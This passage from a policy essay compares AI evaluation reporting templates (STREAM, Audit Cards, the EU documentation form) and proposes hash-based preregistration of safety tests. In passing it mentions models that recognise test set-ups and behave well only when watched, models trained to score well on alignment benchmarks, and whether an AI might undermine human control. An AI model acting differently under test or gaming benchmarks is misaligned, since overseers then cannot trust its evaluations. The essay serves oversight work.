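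| Model performance | Average scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs | Whether 62% was typical or the best of several runs |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why there is no comparison | Whether experts score 40% or 80% |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it and how long staff had to consider the results | Whether the test could have affected the release |

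The template's elicitation field matters most when a developer wants to look safe. A model that refuses half the questions will score badly even if it knows every answer, and its score will greatly understate how capable an assistant it would be for someone who got past the refusals.

STREAM therefore makes it much harder to use the details of a test to make a model look better than it is. But it doesn't require a developer to run any particular test, cover any particular model or publish by any date. It also applies only to chemistry and biology, so a developer could follow it fully and report nothing about deception.

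### Audit Cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, including who carried it out and on what terms. They drew the fields from 25 earlier papers and refined them in interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each field 2 points for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

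| Field | What the report should state | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Why the evaluators chose these methods | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | How the test is supposed to relate to the real world | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the results can't support | 1.30 |
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system tested, the purpose and when the findings will go out of date | 1.25 |
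| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | How much of the system the evaluators could use, with what time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the developer chose the evaluators and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

The reports scored lowest on access and integrity, the two fields readers most need to judge a favorable verdict. Only three of the 20 reports, all by developers, gave any information on integrity. The seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute) scored zero on integrity. Across all nine fields, the outside reports were only slightly fuller, averaging about 0.98 compared with about 0.80 for the developers' reports.

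METR has since improved on this. Its October review opens with what the reviewers had read, what Anthropic could veto and what Anthropic had redacted. Without those details, readers would have overestimated how thoroughly METR had searched for problems, since it had seen only one document.

The template doesn't measure the quality of an evaluation. Staufer and colleagues point out that a report can earn full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed it and explaining why. People can also fill the template's fields with generalities. Eighteen of the 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but ten of those did so only minimally. OpenAI's system card for o1, for instance, discussed limits on what the company had tested but included little about weaknesses in its testing methods.

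Documents from the same developer can also differ widely. Google DeepMind published four of the 20, and their average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. A compulsory template would narrow that range because developers could no longer choose between a thin document and a full one. They would still decide which evaluations to commission and which to publish, and a test that nobody mentioned would have no audit card.

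### The European form and who gets to see it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form. Providers enter their name and the model's release date, size, architecture, input and output types, licence and intended uses. They also describe the training process, the sources and selection of data, and the computing power and energy used.

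Companies that build products on the model receive the parts of the completed form they need to use it properly. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request more, including the figures on computing power and energy. The code only encourages providers to consider publishing the information, but a separate rule requires them to publish a summary of the training content.

This arrangement addresses much of the trade-secret objection, because a company can give a regulator figures that it would never show a competitor. It also creates an independent record, which most AI cases lack. If a developer's public card later turned out to be misleading, the AI Office could compare it with the form. But unraveling depends on readers noticing what a developer left out, and customers and journalists never see the form.

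The form also mostly describes how a provider built a model and includes little about how dangerous the model is. For the most capable models, the code covers those dangers in a separate safety chapter, which requires a framework and a detailed report to the AI Office. The public gets summaries, with sensitive material removed, only where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

Providers can choose which chapters of the code to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the EU's legal duties on transparency and copyright. For a company that signs every chapter, the code largely determines which documents it must give the regulator and sets deadlines for them. The company still has considerable freedom over which safety tests it uses and what it publishes.

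### Registering a test before running it

None of these templates records the tests that a developer ran and left out of its report, but registration could. In an AI registry, a developer would file a dated entry before testing a model, naming the version it planned to test, the benchmark, the settings, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a warning. It would then have to post a result for every entry or explain why it had abandoned the test. As in medicine, the developer could make changes if it declared them.

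Machine-learning researchers have tried this on a small scale. A workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference reviewed research proposals before researchers ran their experiments. In 2023, Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a short registration template for predictive models and tried it out with researchers. Both efforts concerned academic studies, where the aim is to stop people from fooling themselves.

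California's SB 53 already requires safety frameworks that state a company's thresholds in advance. But a registry entry for one model and one test would leave the company less room to decide later what those thresholds mean, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

A serious difficulty in registering AI tests is that they change during development. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may test dozens of intermediate versions of a model and fix the test along the way. Requiring an entry for each run would make the important results hard to find. A workable rule might require registration only for the final round of tests on the version about to be released. This would let developers discard a bad version, as the public would want, but not omit bad results for the version they release.

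Publishing a test can also spoil it. Future models may train on the questions, or learn to recognise the set-up and behave well only when they see it. One limitation Anthropic lists for its risk report is that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. The developer writes a full test plan and publishes only its hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the hash, but changing even one word would change the hash. An auditor who reads the plan later can therefore confirm that the developer didn't alter it. The registry would also have to show how many hashes each developer had filed. Otherwise a developer could register ten plans, run them all and reveal only the one that went best.

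Registration would do more than the other remedies to limit selective reporting of measures, and a deadline for reporting results would limit delay. Registration wouldn't make a developer choose a good test, and it would cover internal models only if the rules included them. Experience in medicine also suggests that a registry needs someone to enforce its rules.

### How much choice to leave developers

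The best argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of these dangers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A law that made one such score the standard could push every developer to improve that score and neglect dangers it doesn't measure. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much can depend on a choice that might be arbitrary in a template.

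Small companies also object that detailed reporting costs them proportionately more. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups, has proposed a short label of basic facts about a model, such as who built it and what it is for. That may be enough for a small company adapting someone else's model. It would be far too little for the largest developers, which can't plausibly claim that detailed reporting is too expensive. Anthropic, for example, expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

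Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the immaturity of the science. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" things that no one yet knows how to verify, and argues that standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't inspect. An accountant can certify a company's cash balance in private because accountants agree on how to count cash, but evaluators of misalignment have no agreed method, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

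The November assessment supports her. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. A trustworthy reviewer's verdict would have been a fair substitute for clear evidence, but another team might have interpreted this evidence differently, and no other team can examine it.

Protecting trade secrets doesn't require hiding all of that evidence permanently. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster, and that reason weakens as competitors catch up. If redactions expired after a year or two, outsiders could then check METR's reading of the evidence. Details of safeguards still in use might have to stay private for longer.
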